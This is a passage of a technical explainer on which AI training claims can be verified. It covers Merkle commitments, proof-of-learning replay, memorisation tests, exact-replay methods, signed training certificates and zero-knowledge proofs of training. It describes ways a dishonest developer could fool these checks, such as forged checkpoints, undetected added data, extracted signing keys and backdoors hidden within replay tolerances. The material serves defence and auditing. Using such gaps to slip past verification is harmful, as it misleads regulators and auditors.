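# Which claims about an AI training process can be verified in principle

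## What a training claim says and what it takes to check one

A training claim is a statement by an AI developer about how it made a model, such as how much computing it used, which texts it trained the model on or left out, what it rewarded, or how many attempts it made before releasing one. Developers put these claims in model cards (documents they publish alongside a model), regulatory filings and contracts. OpenAI wrote in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for example, that it had filtered certain harmful chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear data out of the early stage of training. The EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) offers a scheme for scoring these summaries, with fields as specific as whether the provider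 trained on AI-generated text and which models produced it.

The developer trained the model and makes the claim (cryptographers call this party the prover). The verifier is the outside party that decides whether to accept the claim, such as a regulator, a customer, an auditor or another government. Until recently, verifiers had little except the developer's word. Aguirre and Millet wrote in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (2024) that a developer had no technical means of proving to anyone else how it had trained a model. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2025), Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues listed training data and computing workloads among the things nobody could yet verify well. Liu and Sharma partly closed this gap in *Training Witnesses* (2026). They produced checkable certificates for the training of language models with up to 2 billion weights, far fewer than the leading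 commercial models have. Producing the certificates slowed their largest training run by at most 19%.

### The parts of a training run

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training starts from initial weights, written θ₀, which a program usually sets to random numbers. Computers generate these numbers from a seed, a short number that always produces the same sequence, so one seed can fix every random choice in a run. The developer then feeds the model batches of text in a set order, called the data order, which usually also comes from the seed.

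At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the loss measures how poorly it predicted the token that really came next. If the model gave that token probability p, the loss is −log p: about 0.69 when p is one half, about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The gradient gives, for each weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved. A gradient step moves all the weights slightly the way that lowers the loss. In its simplest form,

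θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; xₜ)

where xₜ is the batch, L the loss and η the step size. Real runs use a more elaborate update that also draws on past gradients, but Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, write them all in the same shape, as one update rule applied again and again from θ₀ to the released weights. A verifier benefits from this regularity: each step is a computation with definite inputs and a definite output, and anyone who holds the inputs can do it over. Developers save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints, and the released model is itself a checkpoint.

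After this first stage, called pre-training, most developers add reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scorer gives each one a number called the reward signal, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer may be a program that runs tests, a person, or another model. Liang and colleagues observe that the training step keeps its form and only the quantity it optimizes changes. But the training data is now generated during the run, so the developer cannot fix it beforehand. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), which posed the general problem of proving what data a model learned from, gives this as the reason its own method does not apply to reinforcement learning.

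The usual measure of a run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. Each is a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number computers use for fractions. A run of 4×10²⁵ FLOP would take 10,000 chips about 46 days if each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second.

A verifier needs a training record to repeat all or part of a run. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training that a model's owner has outsourced, lists what the record must specify: the initial checkpoint, the dataset, the batch schedule, the optimizer and update rule, the randomness, and the numerical configuration. The numerical configuration matters because hardware introduces small numerical differences, and Choi and colleagues warn that two runs from the same record will not end on exactly the same weights. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) adds code versions, software libraries, and start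 and end times, and ties the record to a fingerprint of the model file so that nobody can attach it to another model.

### An invented model card, and how to make it testable

The paragraph below is invented, including the model and archive it mentions. Its seven clauses resemble ones that developers publish or might publish.

In this invented example, a developer makes seven numbered claims about how it trained a model. "We used at most 4×10²⁵ FLOP to train Larch-1 (1). We trained it from scratch (2). Its training data included the Halden News Archive, which we licensed (3), and excluded texts on enhancing pathogens (4). No reward depended on the model's written reasoning (5). The released model came from our only full training run (6). Training made the model honest (7)."

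"Written reasoning" in clause 5 means the working that many current models write out before they answer.

Nobody can check these claims until someone turns each into a test that a computer could run, a procedure that takes the record or the model and returns yes or no. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) define verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can make more or less likely, and they say that claims about AI development are often too vague to assess. Better cryptography does not remove the need to write the test. In ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the developer first fixes its dataset and weights and auditors may later ask for the value of any function of them, but someone still has to write that function.

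To be testable, clause 4 has to name the filter and its settings, as in "no document in the training data triggers filter F", because different filters remove different documents. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an experiment in keeping dangerous biology out of training data, used two filters. One removed every document that matched a blocklist, which took out 9.36% of the documents in the final phase of training. The other passed those matches to a classifier (a small model that sorts texts) and removed only the ones it also flagged, which took out 4.96%. A developer could truthfully write "excluded" after using either filter, though the two datasets would differ by thousands of documents in any large corpus. A verifier with the data can confirm that no document triggers F. Whether F catches everything that would worry a virologist is a separate question about the filter. OpenAI's phrase "certain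 harmful data" doesn't specify a filter, so an outsider has nothing definite to test.

The other clauses need similar work. "Used to train" in clause 1 could cover the final run alone or every experiment that led up to it, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on disclosure, has separate indicators for the two. "From scratch" clearly rules out starting from another model's weights, but may not rule out training on text that another model wrote. "Full" in clause 6 needs a threshold, such as any run that used more than a tenth of the released model's compute. Clause 7 is the hardest to make precise. A verifier could substitute a score on a fixed set of questions, and Liang and colleagues show how a developer could prove such a score without revealing the weights. The verifier would then know how the model did on those questions, but would need a separate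 argument to conclude anything about its honesty.

### Commitments and Merkle trees

A test must run on a fixed model. A developer that knows which texts an auditor will use before settling the weights can tune the model to those texts. The protocol of Liang and colleagues therefore has the developer fix the checkpoint before the auditor chooses the texts. A commitment is a tool for fixing something without showing it.

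Commitments usually rest on a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short number, typically 256 bits. Changing one comma in the file changes the number beyond recognition, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same hash. A developer can publish the hash today and hand over the file in a year, and the verifier, by hashing the file again, will know that it is the same one. (A hash alone does not hide a short or guessable file, since an outsider can hash guesses until one matches. Developers add random padding first to prevent this.)

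One hash for a whole dataset has a drawback: to check any part of it the verifier must see all of it. A Merkle tree removes this. Suppose the dataset has four documents, A, B, C and D. Write H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings end to end. The developer computes

```
h1 = H(A)   h2 = H(B)   h3 = H(C)   h4 = H(D)
h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2)        h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)
root = H(h12 ‖ h34)
```

and publishes only the root. Later the verifier asks to see the third document. The developer hands over C together with h4 and h12. The verifier hashes C to get h3, joins it with h4 and hashes to get h34, joins h12 with that and hashes once more, and compares the result with the published root. If they match, C was the third document when the developer published, because a substitute would have needed the same hash as C. The verifier has seen nothing of A, B or D except hashes. Each doubling of the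 dataset adds one hash to the answer, so for a billion documents the developer hands over about 30.

The tree shows that C belongs to the committed collection, but not that the developer trained on that collection. Choi and colleagues partly address this by making the seed depend on the data. The developer hashes every document, joins the hashes with a random number it chooses, hashes the result, and uses that as the seed for both the initial weights and the data order. Changing one bit of one document then gives a completely different order, and a developer who later wants to pass off a different dataset as the source of the same checkpoints can do no better than guess.

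Hashes also match only when the bytes are identical. A verifier who searches the hashes of the training documents for the hash of a forbidden text will miss a copy with one extra space. For a useful exclusion test, the verifier has to read the text itself or rely on a zero-knowledge proof, in which the developer proves the result of the test and reveals nothing else about the data.

### Completeness and soundness error

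A check can go wrong by rejecting an honest developer or by accepting a false claim. Cryptographers call a check complete if honest developers pass it, and they call the probability that a false claim passes the soundness error. In Choi and colleagues' definition of the problem, the verifier must accept a true record with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and must reject, with probability at least 1 − δ₂, any false record that a cheat could feasibly compute. Both δs are far below one half, and the soundness error is at most δ₂.

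Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, describe AI audits in general as hypothesis tests with false positive and false negative rates. Their terms largely match the ones used here, but soundness is a stricter requirement because the error bound must hold even against a developer who knows the test and picks the lie most likely to pass it. In ordinary statistics, one can often assume that the data weren't chosen to beat the test.

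Suppose a developer commits to a million documents and claims to hold a licence for every one. The verifier opens m of them at random and checks the licences. If a fraction f of the documents have no licence, the claim passes with probability of about (1 − f)ᵐ. With f at 1% and m at 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or roughly 5%. If only ten documents in the million lack a licence, the same check passes 99.7% of the time. A soundness error, the probability that a false claim passes, should therefore be stated together with how much of the claim is false. Choi and colleagues concede that any check that takes much less compute than the original training will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in a few places. In Liu and Sharma's theorem, honest runs pass with probability 1, and the bound on cheating depends on the number of invalid updates in the record. The guarantee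 for their fast implementation also assumes that the developer cannot tamper with a scrambled program that signs the record on the developer's own machines.

The probability that a claim is true after it passes a check depends partly on how likely the verifier thought it was beforehand, so a soundness error of 5% does not make the claim 95% likely to be true. If honest developers always pass and half of all such claims are false, about 5% of the claims that pass will be false. If nine in ten are false, 31% of those that pass will be false.

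### "This happened" and "nothing else happened"

The developer can support clause 3 by producing the archive and the training steps that used it. The developer has nothing to produce for clause 6, because a verifier who saw every detail of one run still would not know whether there was a second.

Nuclear inspectors have worked with this distinction for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) separates the correctness of a state's declaration (whether the declared material is as described) from its completeness (whether there is any other material). Cryptographers use "completeness" in an unrelated sense. By the IAEA's own account, the system it ran until the early 1990s had limited means of checking completeness, and the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq forced it to add more. An additional protocol of 1997 gave inspectors wider access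 and more information. Even so, the agency often does not conclude that a state's declaration is complete. According to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the protocol in force that year. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use for 75 of them, but for 61 it could conclude this only about the declared material.

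For AI the corresponding quantity is coverage, meaning how much the verifier knows about the full set of computers on which relevant work could have been done. Some "nothing else" claims depend less on coverage. Clause 4, about pathogen texts, concerns everything that shaped one particular set of weights. If the record runs without a gap from random initial weights to the released model, it contains all the data that entered those weights, so a verifier can check that something was excluded by searching a long but finite list. Liu and Sharma rely on such a record, and a verifier can use their certificates to check either that training used a given sample or that it did not. (The verifier re-runs only a randomly chosen subset of the steps, so the assurance is statistical.) Without the record, a verifier cannot establish exclusion. As *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points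 out, people can test whether a model reveals information about them, but they cannot verify that the developer never used their data.

A discarded second run is harder to check because no chain connects it to the released weights. It may have run on rented machines in another country and left no trace in anything the developer hands over. A verifier would then need to know about the machines themselves to detect it.

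### What "in principle" means, and four grades of claim

A claim is verifiable in principle if a verifier with ample budget and full access to everything the developer declares could bound the chance of accepting the claim when it is false. The verifier cannot see undeclared machines or know what anyone is thinking. This definition sets aside expense and trade secrecy, though both are severe problems in practice. Choi and colleagues estimate that a government that re-ran every declared training run in full would need as much computing for its audits as all developers combined. Cheaper methods keep appearing, however. They include replay, which re-runs only part of the declared training; zero-knowledge proofs, which can certify every training step or only some property of the training (*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026); and attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of what it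 ran. None of these methods can reveal a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about.

Claims about motive are excluded because checking them would require reading minds. Cen and Alur say that audits which only query a model cannot show what the developer intended. Even a complete training record would not help much, since it lists what the developer did but not why.

Claims then fall into four grades, according to the least that a verifier would need.

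| Grade | What the verifier needs | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable from the finished model | The weights, or enough access to query them | "The training data contained this unpublished report", where the model can recite pages of it |
| Checkable from a record committed in advance | A training record that the developer fixed before it knew what the verifier would check | "The declared run used this corpus" |
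| Checkable only with full coverage as well | The record, plus knowledge of every computer that could have done relevant work | "There was no other full run" |
| Not checkable | Nothing would suffice | "We left those texts out for safety's sake and not to save money" |

Claims in the top two rows are verifiable in principle as they stand. Claims in the third row become verifiable in principle once someone supplies coverage from outside the developer's own declaration. A claim's grade depends on its wording. For example, "the declared run used at most 4×10²⁵ FLOP" requires a record, while "we spent at most 4×10²⁵ FLOP on this model, failed attempts included" also requires coverage.

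The four AI Assurance Levels proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) grade audits rather than claims. They range from a few weeks of testing one system to continuous verification strict enough for a treaty. Audits at the lower two levels cannot detect undisclosed training runs, so a certificate from either does not support a claim like clause 6, however favourable its wording. The third level should catch large undisclosed runs if the accounting of compute is good enough. The fourth is meant to catch fairly small ones, though without an absolute guarantee. By the proposal's rough estimates, an audit at the lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and the upper two levels would cost several million dollars a year. The third level was expected to become possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027 at the earliest, and only with heavy investment beforehand.

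## Checking a declared run by replaying parts of it

A verifier who holds a training record can test it by repeating some of the training. The verifier loads a saved checkpoint, trains on the data that the record lists next, and compares the result with the following checkpoint. If the two sets of weights agree, the declared steps lead from one checkpoint to the other. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini et al., 2021) was the first paper to turn this into a formal protocol, intended to settle disputes over stolen models and to catch hired computing firms that skimp on the work. Most later proposals for checking a developer's claims by replay build on this protocol or try to repair it.

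### Proof-of-learning

In this protocol, the developer saves the weights every k steps and records which examples went into each step, their hashes, and settings such as the step size. To check a stretch of the run, the verifier starts from the saved weights Wₜ, trains for k steps, and compares the result, W′ₜ₊ₖ, with the developer's Wₜ₊ₖ. The two differ slightly even when everyone is honest, because different chips round differently, so the verifier accepts any difference below a tolerance δ.

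Somebody has to decide how small is small enough. Jia and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same data, from different random starts and in different data orders, and used the distance between the two models, d_ref, as a yardstick. Their normalised reproduction error is

ε = maxₜ d(Wₜ₊ₖ, W′ₜ₊ₖ) / d_ref

where d is a distance between two sets of weights and the maximum runs over all the stretches. An error of 0 means that the replay hit every checkpoint exactly. An error of 1 means that it missed at least one by as much as a separately trained model would.

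Replaying the training of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, one step at a time gave an error of about 0.001, where 1 is roughly the distance between unrelated models. Re-running the whole training from the same start and in the same order gave an error of 0.955, because rounding differences grew along the way. Software settings that force deterministic arithmetic reduced this only to 0.569 and lowered the model's accuracy by more than a percentage point. Checkpoints solve the problem because each replay starts from saved weights, so errors have little time to build up. Saving the weights roughly once per pass through the data, which developers commonly do anyway, kept the error well below 1.

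The verifier in this scheme saves computation by replaying only the largest weight changes in each pass through the data. Jia and colleagues reasoned that someone who had not done the training would have to make a few large changes to reach the final weights.

### The assumptions that failed

The scheme depends on forgery taking at least as much computation as honest training. Jia and colleagues supported this with analysis and experiments but had no proof of security. Five months later, in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) produced forgeries that took less computation. They showed that a cheat who may alter the training examples can fit them to the weights it wants, which broke the assumption that the data constrains the path of the weights. They also exploited the freedom to choose the initial weights. The protocol tested only whether those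 weights looked like random draws, and a cheat can choose convenient weights that pass such a test.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that the practical version of this attack needed a loose tolerance. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the verifier allowed a 10% difference after 100 steps. The attack stopped working when Fang and colleagues tightened this to 1% after 10 steps. Their team, which included several of the scheme's original designers, also found deeper faults in it. A fixed tolerance doesn't suit every step, because a margin that is tight for a large update is very loose for a tiny one. Checking only the largest updates is not enough to verify the rest if the cheat can influence which updates are largest.

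Both faults have partial remedies. A tolerance that shrinks with the size of the update stopped every attack known at the time, though Fang and colleagues couldn't prove that it was the best possible. If the steps to check are chosen at random after the developer has submitted the record, a dishonest developer can't influence which ones are checked. More fundamentally, nobody had proved whether knowing the final weights reduces the computation needed to construct a valid path to them. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme robust without a better theory of how neural networks train. Reuel and colleagues therefore listed a version that withstands attack among their open problems.

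In these attacks, the adversary is a thief who has a finished model and wants to claim it as their own without spending much. A developer that lies about its own training is more dangerous, because it has the true record to work from and may be willing to spend more on the lie than on the run itself.

### Fixing the start and testing for memorisation

Choi and colleagues designed their protocol against this stronger opponent, and they ask for two properties. Faithfulness means that the verifier can detect checkpoints that the declared training could not have produced. Uniqueness means that the developer cannot find a different dataset that would lead to the same final weights if someone honestly trained on it. Faithful replay alone is not enough because a developer could, for instance, declare that training began at the finished weights, and the verifier would find nothing wrong with the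 steps.

Choi and colleagues rely on the data-derived seed described earlier to ensure uniqueness. It prevents the developer from picking a convenient starting point. The developer also can't tailor an example to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it has to fix the example before it knows what the weights will be when training reaches it. An example that pushed almost any weights the same way would get around this defence, but Choi and colleagues knew of no way to make one.

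For faithfulness they replay segments of the run, with a different yardstick from the one in proof-of-learning. If Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are neighbouring checkpoints and Ŵᵢ is where the verifier's replay ends, the error is

eᵢ = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

The denominator is the average distance the weights moved during the segment. Suppose a replay ends 0.1 away from the declared checkpoint. If the weights moved about 10 in that segment, the error is 1%. If they moved only 0.1, the error is 100%, and the verifier rejects the segment. With a fixed tolerance for the distance between the replay and the checkpoint, the verifier would have accepted both segments or rejected both.

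Replaying segments is expensive, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheaper test to run on all of them. They found one in a side effect of training: for a while, a language model predicts the text it has just seen better than comparable text it has not. They measure this for a document d and weights W as

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out text) − (loss on d)

If the model's average loss on held-out documents is 3.20 and its loss on d is 3.05, then M is 0.15. The verifier looks at the jump in this quantity from one checkpoint to the next,

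Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

and expects larger jumps for documents that the developer really used between those two checkpoints. This leads to a simple test of the declared data order. The verifier draws documents from the segment and counts how many jump by more than the median for the training data as a whole. If the declared order is false, each document is a coin toss. With 100 documents, 65 or more would beat the median by luck only about 0.2% of the time.

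Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, memorisation of each segment peaked at the checkpoint right after it. They found the same pattern in Pythia, a family of models whose makers published the exact data order, at 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. The pattern was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging for using the method on much larger ones. It faded towards the end of training, when the step size shrinks, and became hard to see in the last checkpoints of the smallest Pythia model. The verifier usually needed only 1% of the documents. The same measurements also gave a fairly tight upper limit on how much of a segment's declared data the developer had skipped, except in the smallest Pythia model.

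The memorisation tests can take as little as 1.3% of the original training compute. The verifier evaluates four samples per segment, each containing 1% of the segment's documents, and evaluating a document takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓. This excludes replay. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so replaying one would add another 5.6%.

The memorisation test cannot detect added data. It checks only whether the model has learnt the documents on the list, so a developer that trained on the whole list plus something else will pass. Choi and colleagues added data to one segment of the GPT-2 run, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more in the form of computer code, and the test missed both additions. The additions did cause an unusually large weight change, and replaying the segment exposed them. But Choi and colleagues concede that their defences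 would miss a modest amount of extra data confined to a few segments, and therefore cannot yet settle copyright complaints or find an inserted backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour). Liu and Sharma later ran the test against their own method and also found that the test could not reliably detect added sequences.

### Why the same run gives different bits

Replay would be simpler if the verifier's weights came out identical to the developer's. The two could then compare hashes, without allowing a tolerance that could hide cheating. Computer arithmetic can prevent this because the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216 because the format can't represent the exact answer. Adding another 1 gives the same result. But adding the two 1s first and then adding their sum to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,218.

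A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI training, splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads. Types of GPU differ in their memory and number of cores, so they divide the work differently and add the numbers in a different order. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software version, seed and deterministic settings. Results were identical across repeated runs on the same type of GPU but differed between types.

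Srivastava and colleagues remove discrepancies between chips by computing in 64-bit arithmetic and rounding each intermediate result to 32 bits. The discrepancies sit in the last few of the 64 bits, so rounding usually removes them. Rounding fails when a result lies so near the boundary between two 32-bit numbers that one chip rounds up and the other down. For those cases the developer logs which way it rounded, and the auditor copies the choice. They got exactly the same weights on all three types of chip when they trained an image classifier with 23 million weights and when they fine-tuned a GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

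The main drawback is the size of the logs. In the GPT-2 experiment, they took up about 18 megabytes per 512-token step, although the auditor had to correct only a couple of dozen values at each step. At that rate, training even a model this small on ten trillion tokens would produce about 350 petabytes of logs.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) avoids logs by making every chip add numbers in the same order. It rewrites the basic operations of a neural network to run in parallel where order makes no difference and in sequence where it does. Training a Llama model with about a billion weights took 67% longer this way on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on a smaller chip.

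Identical results make it possible to settle disputes by what cryptographers call refereed delegation. A client gives the same training job to two or more firms. If the final hashes agree, the client accepts the model. If they differ, a referee compares the hashes of intermediate checkpoints to find the stretch of training where the results first differ, and has the firms re-run it with closer checkpoints until the dispute is narrowed to a single step. The referee then finds the first operation in that step on which the firms disagree and recomputes only that. With 20 checkpoints per round, the firms repeat less than 6% of the training, and the referee needs very little computing power. The client gets the right model as long as one firm is honest, but it has to pay for the training at least twice, which nobody is likely to do for a commercial developer's largest run.

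### Exact replay across a fleet

Both methods leave for future work the case of training on many GPUs, and a frontier run may use tens of thousands. Each chip in such a run computes part of the gradient and the parts are then added together, so the verifier would have to control the order of additions between chips as well as inside them. The rewritten operations also work only in 32-bit arithmetic, because chips follow a common standard less reliably in the shorter formats that developers prefer for speed. So nobody has yet shown that an outside auditor could repeat a frontier run on different machines and get the same hash.

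This is a serious objection to exact replay on other people's hardware, but a weaker one to replay in general. The verifier only has to get from one checkpoint to the next, and over a short stretch the drift is small enough to fall within a tolerance. The verifier can also have the replay done on the original cluster, with the same chips in the same arrangement, which removes the differences between chip types. Choi and colleagues suggest a version of this for verifiers who can't afford the hardware. The developer re-runs a chosen segment and saves checkpoints closer together, and the two repeat this until the remaining stretch is short enough for the verifier to replay.

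Allowing a tolerance leaves room for small changes to the weights, which Choi and colleagues warn someone could use to plant a backdoor. Replaying on the developer's cluster instead requires some assurance that the cluster ran what the verifier asked for.

### How many steps to check

The sampling arithmetic is the same as for the unlicensed documents. When a fraction f of the steps are false and the verifier replays k steps, chosen at random after the developer has committed to the record, the chance of missing every false step is

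(1 − f)ᵏ

The table applies this to a run of 100,000 steps. The verifier replays 1,000 of them, which takes about 1% of the compute used for the original training.

| False steps in 100,000 | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

In the last row, f is 1% and the miss probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁵. As a rule of thumb, a verifier needs about 3/f replays to keep the miss probability at or below 5%, however long the run is. Sampling can therefore detect widespread falsification in a very long run with relatively little compute. It is nearly useless against a single false step, since the verifier would have to replay 95% of the run to have a 95% chance of finding it.

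A developer could hide a lot of undeclared text in one falsely reported step. Each step of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run covered 491,520 tokens, enough to hold several novels. Later training may erase much of what the model learned from that text, but the claim "we did not train on this text" would still be false.

The formula assumes that replay always catches a false step. If replay catches one only with probability q, because the step's effect sometimes falls within the tolerance, the miss probability rises to (1 − qf)ᵏ. With f = 1%, k = 1,000 and q = 10%, it rises from 4 × 10⁻⁵ to 37%. Anyone who reports how many steps a scheme checks should therefore also report how often its replay catches the kind of false step the verifier is worried about.

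### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's certificates combine random replay with a low-overhead record of every step. The record contains short fingerprints of the weights before and after each update, and hashes of the data batch and the optimizer's state (the running averages of past gradients that the update rule uses). Choi and colleagues instead work from checkpoints that may be a thousand steps apart.

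The program computes a fingerprint of the weights, called a sketch, by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed set of random vectors at right angles to one another and hashing the results. This is fast enough to do at every update. The sketch loses information, so some changes to the weights don't affect it. But with l vectors, any such change must alter at least l + 1 weights in every matrix row it touches, so a cheat can't escape detection by altering just one or two.

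The records form a hash chain. Each record contains the hash of the previous one and is signed with a key that the program uses once and then replaces, so nobody can later remove a step from the middle or insert one. After each update, the program derives a random number from the record, which determines whether that update will be replayed. In the experiments, 1% of updates were replayed. Because the record already includes the sketch of the new weights, the developer has committed to the result of a step before it can learn whether the step will be replayed.

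The replay happens during the run on the same machines, which avoids the differences between chip types. The verifier receives the certificate and the initial and final weights, and can check the certificate on a single processor core. Each false step has a 1% chance of being replayed. If replay always exposes a false step, m false steps all escape detection with probability 0.99ᵐ, which first falls below 5% at 299 false steps. In tests on a model with 100 million weights, Liu and Sharma substituted, added and removed training sequences at the rates that published data-poisoning attacks require, spreading the changes evenly over the run. They detected these changes almost every time, and the detection rates closely matched their calculations.

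The guarantee that Liu and Sharma can prove is much weaker than this, because it has to cover a cheat who aims for changes that the sketch can't register. The replay then compares one weight chosen at random, which helps only if that weight was altered. For a sketch of 20 vectors and a change to 21 out of 100 million weights, all in a single row, the proven chance of catching the change is 0.01 × 21/10⁸, or about two in a billion. Real training on undeclared text would alter nearly all the weights, and a change to 21 of them may do nothing, so the bound is probably far too pessimistic about the cheating that verifiers care about. Liu and Sharma also tried to beat the sketch by optimizing for weights that behave differently on chosen sequences while keeping the sketch constant, and every attempt they report left a detectable trace.

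The overhead is low. The largest run, with 2 billion weights, slowed by at most 19% and used at most 11% more memory. But this run was very short, at 100 million tokens, and used two GPUs that spent much of their time waiting for data from each other, so the extra copying could happen in the background. It is unknown whether the overhead would stay this low for a model a hundred times larger on thousands of chips.

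The greater weakness is in how the records are signed. Since the developer controls the machines, software running on them has to certify that the sketches and replays are genuine. Liu and Sharma's proofs assume a cryptographically secure way of doing this, such as a zero-knowledge proof. Their fast version instead uses the scrambled program mentioned earlier, called an attestor, and they state as an engineering assumption that the developer can neither forge its behaviour nor extract its code. They describe some of the surrounding protections as best-effort. A developer that extracted the signing keys could write a valid certificate for a run that never took place. The scheme seems well suited to its intended use, preventing false claims in academic papers and on public leaderboards, but a verifier facing a large company or a government should treat the attestor as a deterrent and ask for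 something stronger.

### "Trained from scratch"

Clause 2 of the invented model card rules out starting from another model's weights. Proof-of-learning tests this by checking whether the initial weights look like draws from the declared distribution. The test is sensitive to ordinary training: on average, a freshly initialized ResNet-20 failed it after seven updates, and the larger ResNet-50 failed after one. The test is much less reliable against someone who designs weights to pass it.

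A committed seed gives much better evidence. The verifier runs the generator on the seed and checks that it produces exactly the declared initial weights. The developer still has some choice over the seed, because Choi and colleagues let it add a 32-bit number so that it can run several experiments. Trying many seeds can help the developer get a lucky model, but it can't copy another model's weights into the initial weights. Choosing the best of n seeds adds at most log₂ n bits of information. That is about 80 bits for a trillion trillion tries, while GPT-2's weights take up billions of bits.

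A developer with a copied model might instead look for a seed from which honest training happens to end at the copied weights. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this search would be hopeless. The units inside a layer of a neural network have no natural order, so anyone can renumber them, moving their weights along with them, without changing what the model computes. A layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ numberings, and a random start is equally likely to lead to any of the renumbered versions of a given end point. The argument holds only if those versions lie far apart. Some simple models reach the same weights from any start, but measurements on realistic networks support the assumption. When Fang and colleagues trained ResNet-20 repeatedly on the same data with different random choices, the finished models lay about 71 apart, although the weights of each had a length of only about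 55.

The seed can verify only the start of a run. A developer could begin honestly, replace the weights with another model's at step 500 and carry on. Only that step would be false, and replaying a random 1% of the steps would miss it 99 times in 100. However, when Choi and colleagues joined two GPT-2 runs together, the weight change at the join stood out sharply from those around it, and the later checkpoints showed no sign of having memorised text from before the join. When they disguised a jump by inserting artificial checkpoints between the two ends, those checkpoints failed the memorisation test. A verifier checking this clause should therefore measure the weight change in every segment, which takes almost no compute, and replay any segments that stand out.

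Liu and Sharma want their method to work for fine-tuning as well, so their certificates do not cover the origin of the initial weights. But their verifier receives those weights and could check them against a committed seed. If the developer started from an existing model, Jia and colleagues would have the developer supply that model's record too, and so on back to a random start. The assurance weakens with each added record. If each of three records has a 99% chance of being sound, the whole chain has about a 97% chance.

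Sometimes there is no record, only two finished models and a suspicion that one descends from the other. Liu and Sharma cite work by Zhu and colleagues on statistical tests of independence for language models. The renumbering of units shows how a test of this sort can work. The verifier measures how similar the weights of the two models are, then renumbers the units of one model at random and measures again, 999 times over. If the models come from separate random starts, the original numbering is nothing special and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the highest similarity. If one began as a copy of the other, the original numbering will almost certainly win. (The copier could have renumbered the units too, so a practical test has to match them up first.)

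A clear match in such a test would refute the claim that the model was trained from scratch, and the verifier wouldn't need the developer's help to show it. Finding no match would rule out copying only from the model the verifier had for comparison. The developer may have started from another model that nobody has released.

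## Checking a declared run by cryptographic proof or trusted hardware

Replay has a privacy problem because someone other than the developer must hold the data and the weights to repeat the steps. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaks information about the data and needs a third-party auditor whom both sides trust. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem, as does a chip that signs a record of what it ran. The proof relies on mathematics that anyone can examine, while a verifier using the chip has to trust its maker and trust that nobody has tampered with it.

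### What a proof of training states

The developer first publishes commitments to its dataset, its initial weights and its final weights. It then produces a file, the proof, for the following statement, in which U is the declared update rule:

*I know a dataset D and weights θ₀ and θ_T that match the published commitments, and T applications of U, starting from θ₀ and using batches from D, give θ_T.*

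Anyone can check the proof with a short program, usually in seconds, and learns nothing about D or the weights except that the statement is true. The proof covers every step of the run, whereas a verifier who samples steps can miss a single false one. The soundness error is tiny, but the guarantee holds only against cheats with feasible computing power. Liang and colleagues calculate about 127 bits of security for their system, so breaking it should take about 2¹²⁷ operations.

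The rule U usually has to be public. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training therefore expose the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, even though they hide the data and the weights.

### One gradient step

Take a model with a single weight w, which predicts w·x for an input x, and let the loss be half the squared error. The weight is 2, the step size is 0.1, and the batch is one example with x = 3 and a correct answer of y = 5. The training step consists of four equations:

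```
prediction   p  = w · x         = 6
error        e  = p − y         = 1
gradient     g  = e · x         = 3
new weight   w′ = w − 0.1 · g   = 1.7
```

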